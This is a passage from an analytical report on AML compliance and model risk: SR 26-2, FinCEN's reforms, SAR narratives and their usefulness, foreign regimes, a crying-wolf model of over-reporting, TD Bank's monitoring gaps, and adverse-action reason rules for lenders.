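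The change in legal status is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already written in 2021 that the old guidance lacked the force of law. They now go further and promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism," but a footnote allows supervisors to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of models. If a broken data feed kept all wire transfers out of a bank's model for a year and nobody noticed, examiners could still act, because the bank would be breaking the AML rules. If the model appeared to work but nobody at the bank could explain it, examiners would have to show that this broke a law or made the bank unsafe, which is much harder than pointing to missing documentation.

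SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly, and left each bank's own risk management to decide on suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers neither the simplest systems in an AML department nor the most opaque. It excludes the flooring firm's cash filter, which is only a rule, and would exclude a language model that drafted the SAR narrative, but it covers the model that produced the 0.94 score. The OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future."

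### How an encouragement to write closure notes hardened

The agencies have also withdrawn a demand that banks give reasons for individual decisions not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Giving reasons had been optional, but it became compulsory without anyone passing a rule.

FinCEN traces its advice on documenting decisions about whether to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) to an issue of the BSA Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (May 2006), a periodical with tips for institutions that file them. In FinCEN guidance reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, institutions are "encouraged to document SAR decisions," including final decisions not to file. Supervisors later used firmer wording in the FFIEC examination manual, writing that banks "should" document these decisions and give the specific reason.

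Banks had an incentive to comply because an examiner can criticise a missing note but is unlikely to criticise an unnecessary one. If a court later convicts a customer whose alert the bank closed, the note is the bank's evidence that somebody considered the alert. A note takes a few minutes to write, and the consequences of not having one could be severe. A bank that reasons like this will write notes on everything, whether they are officially "encouraged" or "required."

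By September 2025 the Treasury had taken up the industry's complaints. Orrick's *Treasury's Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025) reports a speech in which John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial crime, said that "every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans." The next month FinCEN and the supervisors stated that banks were neither required nor expected to document a decision not to file a SAR. A bank that chooses to document the decision can usually write a short statement, with more detail in complex cases.

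In the same set of answers, FinCEN said that another piece of its advice had turned into an expectation, though it did not explicitly say so about its 2006 encouragement. In October 2000 it had suggested, as "a general rule of thumb," that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a duty to carry out a separate review of the customer after each report. Something similar seems to have happened with SR 11-7. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

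Closure notes were useful, even if most of them were defensive. If an analyst wrongly believed a customer's inheritance story, a model trained on the bank's past alerts will learn to treat similar customers as harmless. A note that says "customer reports inheritance, no documents seen" would let a validator find that closure and remove it from the training data. Without the note, the closure looks the same as a correct one. FinCEN's answer still allows banks to keep such notes, but they now have to decide for themselves whether the notes are worth the time.

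### What the programme proposals would add

SR 26-2 took effect when the agencies issued it, but the wider AML reform is still only a proposal. FinCEN published the proposal on April 7, 2026, ten days before SR 26-2, and summarises it in *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026). The proposal separates "establishing" an AML programme from "maintaining" it. A bank establishes its programme by designing one with internal controls based on its risks, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and staff training. It maintains the programme by carrying it out in all material respects.

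A bank that has properly established its programme would generally face enforcement or significant supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it. In the earlier example of the bank that closed forty alerts in a week with the same sentence, an examiner could still object, but to take significant action would have to show that the closures were a significant failure in themselves or part of a systemic one. The examiner's agency would also have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' written notice first, except in urgent cases.

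In the proposal, FinCEN also wants examiners and auditors not to substitute their own subjective judgement for the bank's. This is reasonable where a bank has weighed the evidence and reached a defensible view, but it could discourage examiners from asking the awkward questions that effective challenge depends on. When considering action against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider, among other factors, whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. Banks would therefore have a new incentive to adopt AI while supervisors ask them to explain less about it.

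FinCEN also wrote that it "is aware of and shares industry concerns" about whether model risk management is appropriate for AML programmes and how much of a burden it is. It asked for comments and planned to work on the issue with the bank supervisors. The supervisors withdrew the 2021 AML statement ten days later, which looks like a first result, although their published reasons for SR 26-2 are more general. FinCEN's fact sheet does not explain why the principles would be inappropriate. The lack of known outcomes would justify changing how banks validate AML models, but not reducing the amount of validation.

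Comments on FinCEN's version were due by June 9. The Federal Reserve published its matching proposal on July 7, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Why officials want less explanation, and what critics fear

In FinCEN's announcement of the April proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork" rather than by their ability to stop criminals. FinCEN promised to move AML away from being a "check-the-box" exercise. Hurley had explained the reasoning more fully in his September speech. He wanted to treat law enforcement as the system's customer, send it useful information instead of noise, and concentrate on the most serious threats. Supervisors would replace "subjective" assessments of process with "objective" measures of output.

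The bank supervisors justified SR 26-2 by citing fifteen years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted each bank to fit its practices to its own risks.

Much of this agrees with the sociologists. A bank whose analysts spend their day on files that an auditor can trace fits both Power's account and Meyer and Rowan's. But the officials' remedy requires an output to measure, and the supervisors had pointed out five years earlier that AML models often lack one. One possible measure, discussed in a later section, is how useful banks' reports are to the police. Even a good version would cover only the customers whom banks report. A model that missed every human trafficker among the bank's customers could still score well if its reports on tax evaders were useful.

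The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and slowed careful banks down, but it objects that the agencies removed one framework for generative and agentic AI without supplying another. The article blames part of the 2008 crisis on models that nobody had challenged independently. It also argues that systems of several AI agents create a new problem, because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner and a validator, but it is less clear who is responsible for an error that passes through five agents.

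The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI, because they can always ask about safety and soundness. If this is right, banks will face the old questions without knowing which answers are acceptable. They will then probably guess what the examiner wants, copy one another, and write down more than they need, as they did with closure notes. Edelman's work on employment law suggests the same, because vague law led employers to invent their own signs of compliance. The article offers no evidence from AML examinations since April, so this is only a forecast, but it suggests that relaxing an official demand for documents may not reduce their number by much.

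The same article also warns that paperwork such as an AI policy and a list of approved tools can make a bank look safe when it isn't, and points out that Enron had a risk committee. So the two sides agree that banks have produced many records of little value, but disagree about whether supervisors should respond by asking for fewer records or better ones.

### How other jurisdictions treat the same models

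In the Netherlands, a dispute over methods went to court. The online bank bunq used data analysis to learn what its customers used their accounts for, while the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), expected more conventional questions at the start. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on this point, though not on every other. Dutch law sets what banks' checks must achieve and leaves them some freedom in how to achieve it, and DNB had not shown that bunq's method fell short. The ruling in *bunq v DNB*, which many people took as a victory for AI in AML, did not release banks from explaining their systems. A bank that wants to defend an unusual method in court will need to explain it well.

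Interviews from the year before the ruling show how unclear the Dutch demand for explanation was. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 employees of three large banks and two supervisors about three uses of AI, including AML. It lists ten types of information that could support an explanation, such as the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the accuracy of the system and the people accountable for it. The supervisors considered all ten relevant to their work. Of the two banks interviewed about AML, one agreed on nine and partly on the tenth. The other thought that supervisors needed only four, not including the reasons for a particular outcome.

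The sample is small, and Kuiper and colleagues point out that the bank staff may have known less about the law than the supervisors did. Still, two banks under the same law had very different ideas of what their supervisor wanted to know. One supervisor said it allowed any type of AI for AML as long as the bank could properly explain it, both internally and to the supervisor. It had no definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each case separately.

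This vagueness had the advantage of leaving room for complex models. One bank used an interpretability tool called SHAP to show its investigators which features had contributed most to each alert. Another reported that machine learning had reduced its false alarms and missed cases, though the interviewers did not test this independently. The rules for credit risk were much stricter, and they kept opaque models out, which left models that people could understand. Banks mostly used simple statistical models, and the one that a bank described in detail had 10 to 15 variables. A new model had to run in the background for at least three years before approval, and the first bank to introduce a new method could expect to wait at least another year and a half or so.

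The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports bank supervisors, examined this trade-off in a 2025 paper on explainability. It found that existing guidance often assumes banks can explain their models, which is difficult for the most complex AI. It also found serious weaknesses in the available explanation techniques. It suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models in some uses if the bank added other safeguards. SR 26-2 also relaxes the demand for explanations, but the American agencies were less specific about what a bank should do in return.

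Hong Kong has kept the demand for explanation and added a demand for results. In the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (June 2026), the official in charge of AML writes that institutions "must be able to explain how models operate" and how they validate the outcomes. Senior managers and boards remain responsible. The authority also expects evidence that AI detects crime better, not just that it saves time.

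The paper's case studies show how hard it is to supply both. A global bank reported 60% fewer false positives and two to four times as much suspicious activity detected, but it listed explainability among the challenges it had to overcome. At another bank, business and risk staff used their own knowledge and judgement to check whether the model's outcomes were explainable. That will catch absurd results, but an expert can usually think of a plausible reason for a high score, whether or not that reason produced the score. The same bank's model rated 42% of customers as high risk when the old rules had rated them medium. The authority presents this as better detection, but the model could equally be overestimating risk, and comparing the two systems cannot show which is right. These are success stories in a publication meant to encourage adoption, so other banks' results may well be worse.

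The European Union has gone furthest in giving customers rights. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use automated processes, including AI, in their AML decisions. If such a process leads a bank to refuse or end a customer relationship, a person must be meaningfully involved in the decision, and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome. The regulation makes an exception for reports of suspicion. If the owner of the flooring firm banked in Europe and lost the account because of a model's score, the bank would have to explain the closure but would still keep any report to the authorities secret.

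## What has suspicious activity reporting produced, understanding or paperwork?

US banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996, long enough to judge whether the written reasons in them are worth the effort. Investigators use the reports heavily, but most of the evidence for their value concerns the names, accounts and amounts they contain. Much of that evidence would be the same if the form had no space for reasons.

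### How much investigators use the reports

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of them. Staff at 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database directly, and FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches that year.

The number of searches is weaker evidence of SARs' usefulness than it looks. The searches cover all Bank Secrecy Act reports, and the database receives more than four currency transaction reports for every SAR. About 96% of the searches came through federal agencies' own systems, which have FinCEN's data built in. FinCEN's search tool also lets users import lists of names, so one investigator may account for hundreds of searches. A search presumably counts whether or not it finds anything useful.

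The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, provide better evidence. In 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act report. This could largely be coincidence. Institutions file about 26 million SARs and cash reports a year, so a tax cheat who runs a cash business will probably be in the database whether or not a report helped to catch them. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the 11.7% of cases that began with a report. Nine in ten of those reports were SARs, so about one IRS criminal case in ten exists because an institution filed a SAR.

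Like the 88.6%, the FBI's figures don't show that the reports helped. The FBI linked SARs or cash reports to 47.6% of its active investigations into organised drug crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. A year earlier, FinCEN gave these figures as 40% and 16.2%. A link means only that a report exists on someone in the case.

For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. More than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Investigators who used the reports found them relevant most often for identifying new suspects or expanding a case already under way. FinCEN's own survey was more favorable, with 91% of respondents calling the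 data valuable, but the respondents were about 1,400 users of its search tool, and people who find the data useless have probably stopped using the tool.

Many police officers never see the reports. More than 85% of federal law enforcement offices have direct access to the database, but only 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones do, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Local agencies can ask for a search, but GAO estimated that few did in 2018, and some may not know the reports exist.

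None of this is much evidence about the narratives. An investigator who discovers a second bank account by searching for a suspect's name would have found it even if the form had no narrative. Many large cases involve so many reports that the connections between accounts probably matter more than any one bank's explanation. FinCEN gives annual awards for cases that made good use of the reports, and the 37 cases nominated in 2025 involved 16,172 reports, or about 437 each.

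Reasons should matter more to someone who has no suspect yet and must choose which reports to pursue. According to the IRS, teams of investigators in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to make that choice, and assign the promising reports to an agency as leads. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. They are probably a bank analyst's best audience. A team can learn from the narrative about the flooring firm how far the cash exceeded what the owner had led the bank to expect, whereas a bare form would show only the deposits.

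### What FinCEN learned from reading in bulk

FinCEN's September 2026 analysis of investment scams is better evidence that narratives are useful. In these scams, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger online and persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports that institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025. In these reports, institutions linked $12.7 billion of activity to suspected scams, though this figure is not a total of proven losses.

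The reports let FinCEN describe how the scammers worked. They posed as romantic partners, new friends or business contacts, and built websites and apps that imitated real investment services. FinCEN also issued an alert listing warning signs for banks.

Some of this information could hardly have come from payment data. A bank's records might show that a retired teacher wired $80,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange, but not that she thought she was investing with a boyfriend she had never met. Someone at the bank would have to ask her and write down the answer. Because the banks mostly recorded customers' stories, FinCEN learned how scammers behave, which is valuable, but not how the banks' systems choose which customers to flag or which victims they miss.

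A second analysis, Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026), gives some evidence that reporting tracks events. It describes 67,540 reports filed over three years. The number fell from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, while illegal crossings of the southwest border also fell sharply. If institutions filed these reports only as a ritual, the number should have stayed about the same. But institutions may also have been reacting to changes in what officials asked for, and a tick-box marked "smuggling" might have shown the same fall.

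Bulk analysis can also become circular. Once FinCEN publishes warning signs, banks look for customers who match them, and the next analysis will find more such customers. A scam with different signs could go unnoticed for a long time while the reports seemed to confirm one another.

### The industry's 4%

Critics of SARs most like to cite a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry body for large banks that regards the current regime as "outdated and misaligned." *Getting to Effectiveness*, the institute's report on the survey, says that these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people on this and related work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. Among the banks that recorded inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

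The median is the figure for the middle bank, which can be far from the share of all reports that got follow-up. Suppose that two banks file 10,000 reports each and get follow-up on 2% and 4% of them, while a third files 100,000 and gets follow-up on 10%. The median is 4%, but investigators followed up on nearly 9% of the reports. The survey therefore doesn't support the Bank Policy Institute's claim, in a later summary, that "only about 4 percent of those SARs" resulted in any follow-up, which applies the median to all 640,000 reports.

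The follow-up rate also understates how often reports are used. If an investigator finds the flooring firm in the database, reads the narrative and adds the foreign company to a list of suspects, the bank isn't told and records no follow-up. The same is true when FinCEN includes a report in an analysis of scams, or when a report becomes useful ten years later. A good narrative could lower the follow-up rate, because the investigator has fewer questions to ask.

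GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that the agencies mostly don't keep track of what they use, which makes the matter harder to settle. Without better data, the 4% is best read as a rough lower bound for the median bank in one small group. It is still worryingly low, because even if investigators used five times as many of that bank's reports as they followed up, four out of five would have gone unused.

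### What the reasons in British reports looked like

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, assessed suspicious activity reports by reading some of them, a more direct test than counting searches and inquiries. Its *Anti-money laundering* (2019) describes this as the first independent analysis of its kind in the UK.

British businesses also file SARs, including one type with no close American equivalent. A bank or law firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. Consent protects it from prosecution for money laundering. Officials must answer these requests, called authorised disclosures, within seven days, so a poor request wastes their time. The Commission concentrated on authorised disclosures, sampling 536 of them and 100 ordinary reports, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious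 Activity Reports*.

About 15% of the authorised disclosures did not meet the legal threshold of suspicion, so nobody needed to file them. The Law Gazette puts the number at 4,121 between October 2015 and March 2017. Ropes & Gray's *Anti money laundering Law Commission proposes reforms to the SARs regime* (2019) notes that only 52.4% of the sampled reports properly set out reasonable grounds for suspicion, meaning at least one objective ground.

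British law requires only suspicion, a state of mind that need not be reasonable. One would therefore expect some reports to lack objective grounds, and these could still be lawful. If all the reports with objective grounds met the legal threshold, about a third of the sample satisfied the law without giving the reader any fact that supported the suspicion.

The Commission attributed poor reports to several causes. Employees can go to prison if they handle criminal money or fail to report it, which makes them cautious. They must also follow complicated rules, and some don't know what "suspicion" means. Fear of criticism from a regulator also encourages defensive filing. Some firms told the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international AML standards, that they sometimes reported unusual transactions without analysing them further.

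An American lawyer recalls something similar in Adams & Reese's *SAR quality over quantity*. Many reports rested largely on cash activity, amounts near a threshold, or unusual but lawful conduct. They often left out information that investigators needed, although bankers had spent a lot of time writing them. This is only one person's recollection, but it comes close to describing ritual documentation.

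Two former police superintendents and the criminologist Mike Levi told the Commission not to conclude from the shortage of evidence that the British system was failing. They said that some reports had led to excellent results, but that the police had not told the National Crime Agency about them and the agency had not told the banks. They preferred to spend money on studying successful cases rather than on cutting the number of reports. The Commission also accepted that any report may contain a useful name or phone number.

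That is a good argument for keeping the reports, but it doesn't show that the reasons in them are sound. People who ask for consent want legal protection, so the reports in the British sample may be more defensive than most, and US narratives follow different rules. For both reasons, the sample doesn't show that half of American SARs lack objective grounds.

### How fines can make reports less informative

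In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modelled why banks might report too much and why this would matter. He named the problem after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that the villagers began to ignore him.

As an invented example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering (the real share is much lower). The bank examines each payment and gets a signal, bad or fine, that is right 80% of the time. So 80 of the 100 laundering payments look bad, but so do 180 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 260 payments that look bad, 31% are laundering, compared with only 2.7% of the 740 that look fine.

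Ideally, the bank would report the 260 and leave the rest alone. But the government fines the bank only when it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. A report on an honest customer brings no fine. Suppose that each report costs the bank $50 in staff time, and that investigators discover the truth about 5% of the payments the bank doesn't report. For a payment that looks fine, the bank has two options:

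- report it, at a cost of $50;
- say nothing, at an average cost of 2.7% × 5% × the fine.

Once the fine passes $37,000, reporting is cheaper for the bank than not reporting, so it reports every payment, even those it thinks are 97% likely to be honest.

In the model, investigators can see whether the bank filed a report but not how the payment looked to the bank. If the bank reports only payments that look bad, investigators know where to concentrate. By the model's formulas, they would learn the truth about 57% of the reported payments and 5% of the others. If the bank reports every payment, they can do no better than spread their effort evenly.

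| | Bank reports what looks bad | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 260 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a reported payment is laundering | 31% | 10% |
| Payments investigators get to the truth about | 185 | 185 |
| Laundering payments they find | about 47 | 18 or 19 |

The bank's extra 740 reports have made the first 260 less useful. Investigators establish the truth about the same number of payments as before but find less than half as much laundering. They do no better than if the bank had reported nothing, because when every payment is reported, the reports don't help them choose which ones to investigate.

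Without a fine, the bank would have no reason to examine payments. If examining one costs $20, the fine in this example must be at least $8,250 to make the examination worthwhile. Takáts therefore recommended moderate fines. He also suggested charging banks a fee for each report. A $100 fee would raise the cost of a report from $50 to $150, so the bank would report everything only if the fine exceeded $111,000.

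Takáts expected new technology to have the opposite effect by making reporting cheaper. Suppose that software drafts the reports and the cost falls to $5. The bank now reports everything once the fine passes $3,700, but it still takes a fine of more than $5,000 to make it examine payments, so no fine produces useful reports. Language models that write SAR narratives could have this effect unless something else discourages unnecessary reports.

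### Does pressure spoil the reports in practice?

Takáts found that US data fitted his model. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions had come to see filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

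The banking industry has long made the same complaint about incentives. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, presented to the US Senate in 2018, compared banks to police officers who risk dismissal mainly when they fail to write a ticket or make an arrest, and who would therefore probably write a lot of tickets.

The prosecution data are weak support, though. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so a drug conviction that began with a SAR wouldn't appear. Many other things also changed in those years, including federal investigators' priorities after the September 11 attacks.

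Italian data allow a better test. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed records of AML inspections and of the quantity and quality of each bank's reports. It compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the banks equally. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

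This is evidence that pressure on banks can produce more than junk reports. It is consistent with the model, in which pressure helps at first by making banks look harder at their customers. The Italian banks may have been at that stage. Inspections also differ from the fines in the model because an inspector can tell a bank what it is doing wrong. If supervision can increase useful reporting, reducing supervision because banks file too much could lose good reports along with bad ones.

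### What the model implies for written reasons

Takáts modelled the number of reports rather than their wording, but he assumed that a bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report. A report's narrative is meant to convey that knowledge. If the bank in the example wrote "this looks bad" on 260 reports and "this looks fine, but we are reporting it anyway" on 740, investigators could set the 740 aside, and over-reporting would do little harm beyond wasting the bank's time.

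So honest narratives could solve the problem of crying wolf, but the incentives that make the bank over-report also discourage it from writing them. An examiner who reads "we think this customer is probably innocent" may ask why the bank filed a report. If the customer turns out to be a criminal, the sentence becomes evidence of poor judgement. It is safer for the bank to describe all 1,000 payments as unusual and without apparent lawful purpose, but then the narratives, like the reports, no longer help tell customers apart.

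Excess length can also make reports less informative. A bank that fears blame for leaving something out will include every transaction and search result, and the reader has to find the few facts that matter. Takáts saw a possible parallel in company reporting, where the average annual report of large US firms grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. Notes on decisions not to file, which US agencies no longer expect, would have a similar problem. If a bank writes a careful-sounding note for every closed alert, a validator can't tell from the notes which closures were doubtful.

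The facts in a narrative should be more reliable than the judgements. An analyst who wants to look diligent can call any customer suspicious, but can't easily report nine cash deposits when there were three. If two narratives both describe the activity as "highly unusual," a reader can still compare the amounts, dates and explanations. This is a reason to ask analysts for more checkable facts and fewer conclusions.

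The model also helps to explain how investigators can praise the reports while officials complain about them. Simons (2025), in *ACAMS 2025*, reports that the Treasury's John Hurley criticised "not-so-useful" SARs in September 2025, even though 91% of respondents to FinCEN's survey for that fiscal year called the data valuable. Extra reports barely hinder an investigator who searches for a name, because reports on other people don't appear in the results, but they greatly hinder a review team that has to read many reports and choose the best. Searching has become more important than Takáts's model allows for, so the damage from over-reporting is probably smaller than he predicted, but it falls on the review teams, who depend most on the reasons given in the reports.

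### What TD Bank never had to explain

The evidence so far concerns activity that an institution noticed. On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its AML failures, and FinCEN penalised it the same day. That penalty made up most of the $1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed that fiscal year.

According to the Justice Department, TD's automated monitoring left out whole types of transaction, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion. Criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank.

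A payment that no system screens can't raise an alert, and without an alert an analyst usually has no case to write up and no decision to justify. Tellers can still notice odd behaviour, but they can't watch trillions of dollars in transfers. An examiner could in principle have read every SAR the bank filed in those years, found all the reasons excellent, and learned nothing about the unscreened 92%.

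Better explanations of the monitoring model wouldn't have exposed the gap either, if they covered only the payments that reached the model. An interpretability tool can estimate why a customer scored 0.94, but it can't analyze payments that never entered the system. A learned model could make such a gap harder to notice. If its developers train it on past alerts, the data will contain no examples of criminals who used the unmonitored channels, and the model will still appear to work when tested on the same data.

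To find this sort of failure, an examiner has to compare the types of payment a bank processes with the types its monitoring system receives. This takes a list of data feeds and some persistence, but no insight into the model.

Defenders of documentation can reply that records made the enforcement case possible. The Justice Department said that the bank's internal auditors and its supervisors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme. Because these concerns were in writing, prosecutors could show that the bank had known about its problems for years. Without such records, the bank could have claimed to have made an honest mistake.

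This is a real benefit and matters for deterrence. But the records helped assign blame after the money had moved, and the useful ones were criticisms of the whole programme rather than reasons for reporting individual customers. The auditors seem to have understood enough of the problem to warn about it, but no one had both the power and the will to act on the warning.

### How the reasons do on the four conditions

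Most of the favourable evidence, including the searches, the IRS cases and GAO's survey, is about reports as a whole. There is much less evidence about the reasons inside them, mainly the British sample, FinCEN's reading of the scam reports and the complaints of people who have to use narratives. This evidence supports different conclusions about the four conditions set out earlier.

There is almost no evidence on whether the stated reason matches what produced the decision. GAO asked investigators whether the reports were useful, but a report can be useful whatever led the bank to file it. The Law Commission checked whether the reports contained objective grounds, but a report could contain excellent grounds that the analyst found only after deciding to file. Testing this would require comparing the narratives with the alerts and scores behind them, and with the customers the bank did not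 report.

Banks do better at giving reasons that a reader can test, at least when they state facts, as in the flooring firm's narrative. The British result suggests that many reports don't meet this standard when the law requires only suspicion. This condition is the easiest to improve, because a form can prompt for specific facts. The Law Commission recommended such a form for the UK, with questions tailored to the type of business filing the report.

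Banks rarely face consequences for giving bad reasons. GAO reports that US examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year between 2015 and 2018. But the rules mostly concern whether a bank has the right programme and files the right reports on time. An examiner who accepts the bank's interpretation of the facts won't penalise a weak argument in a complete file. The Law Commission wanted officials to regularly analyse samples of SARs, with advice from an expert board. If the officials told each bank what they found in its reports, a bank that wrote empty narratives would at least know that they had noticed.

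The weakest point is feedback on results to the person who made the decision. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found in 2019 that agencies gave institutions some feedback on the usefulness of their reports, but not regularly or broadly. Three years later GAO explained that FinCEN could not give comprehensive feedback because law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports. An analyst can therefore write narratives for ten years without learning which ones helped catch anyone, so practice won't improve their judgement much.

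In March 2025 the IRS's criminal investigators announced a partnership with financial institutions called CI-FIRST (the F stands for "feedback"). If it works, some banks will learn which of their reports led to a case. Banks still get little feedback on most reports beyond an occasional inquiry from an investigator, which is why the industry came to rely on a figure as poor as the 4%.

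## Must the stated reason be the real one?

The analyst who writes the SAR has to state facts that make the activity suspicious, but the law does not require the bank to explain why its model flagged the flooring firm. Nine cash deposits just under $10,000 are equally suspicious whether the alert came from a learned model, the old cash filter or a teller.

Facts like these are a justification: they support the decision whether or not they caused it. A causal explanation is an account of what produced the decision. The two can differ without anyone lying. Suppose the model gave the flooring firm a high score mainly because the account was fourteen months old. The analyst doesn't know this and writes about the deposits. Every sentence of the narrative is true, and an investigator can use it, but the narrative doesn't explain the score.

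US lending law requires lenders to give the reason that actually caused a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses the owner of the flooring firm a personal loan. The owner's low income would have been a good reason to refuse, but the lender's model lowered the owner's score for working in construction. A letter that gives low income as the reason would break the law, even though the owner's income is low.

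The difference comes mostly from what the readers need. An investigator wants to know about the customer and cares little how the bank noticed. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the lender used wrong information or discriminated, and what might change its decision. A justification is of little use to the applicant, because a lender that refuses people for their race can usually find something else in the file to justify the refusal.

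Discussions of AI in banking sometimes conflate the two. Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, interviewed bank managers and software developers in Eastern Europe. They write that banks must justify their compliance decisions to regulators, auditors and customers, but struggle to do so because many AI models are hard to interpret. This is less of a problem for a single SAR, since the analyst can justify the report from the account records. It becomes serious when an examiner asks about the model itself.

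In AML, there is also a case for wanting to know what actually caused a model to flag a customer. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that AI systems increasingly shape what counts as suspicious, and that human reviewers may come to defer to them. If the model flags customers in one district more readily than in others, every narrative may be well supported while the bank misses identical behaviour elsewhere.

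### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The duty applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

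The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, officially interprets Regulation B in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record which that person reviewed. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score, so an employee can't supply better ones afterwards.

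This is a limited causal explanation. A lender has to name the factors but need not say how or why they counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The rule suits the older type of credit scoring, in which an applicant gets points for each factor and the lender adds them up. The CFPB accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons, and any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 150:

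| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Income | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 30 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the comparison with applicants who barely passed produces card balances and length of residence. The comparison with all applicants produces income and length of residence. The lender may use either comparison. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

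The "actual" reasons depend partly on the choice of comparison, even in a system anyone can understand. This does limited harm with a scorecard, because a sceptic with the table can check every number in it, but a complex learned model has no such table.

### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify accurately why they refused someone. It concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In effect, a lender may not use a model that it cannot explain. An endnote added that explanation tools only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models."

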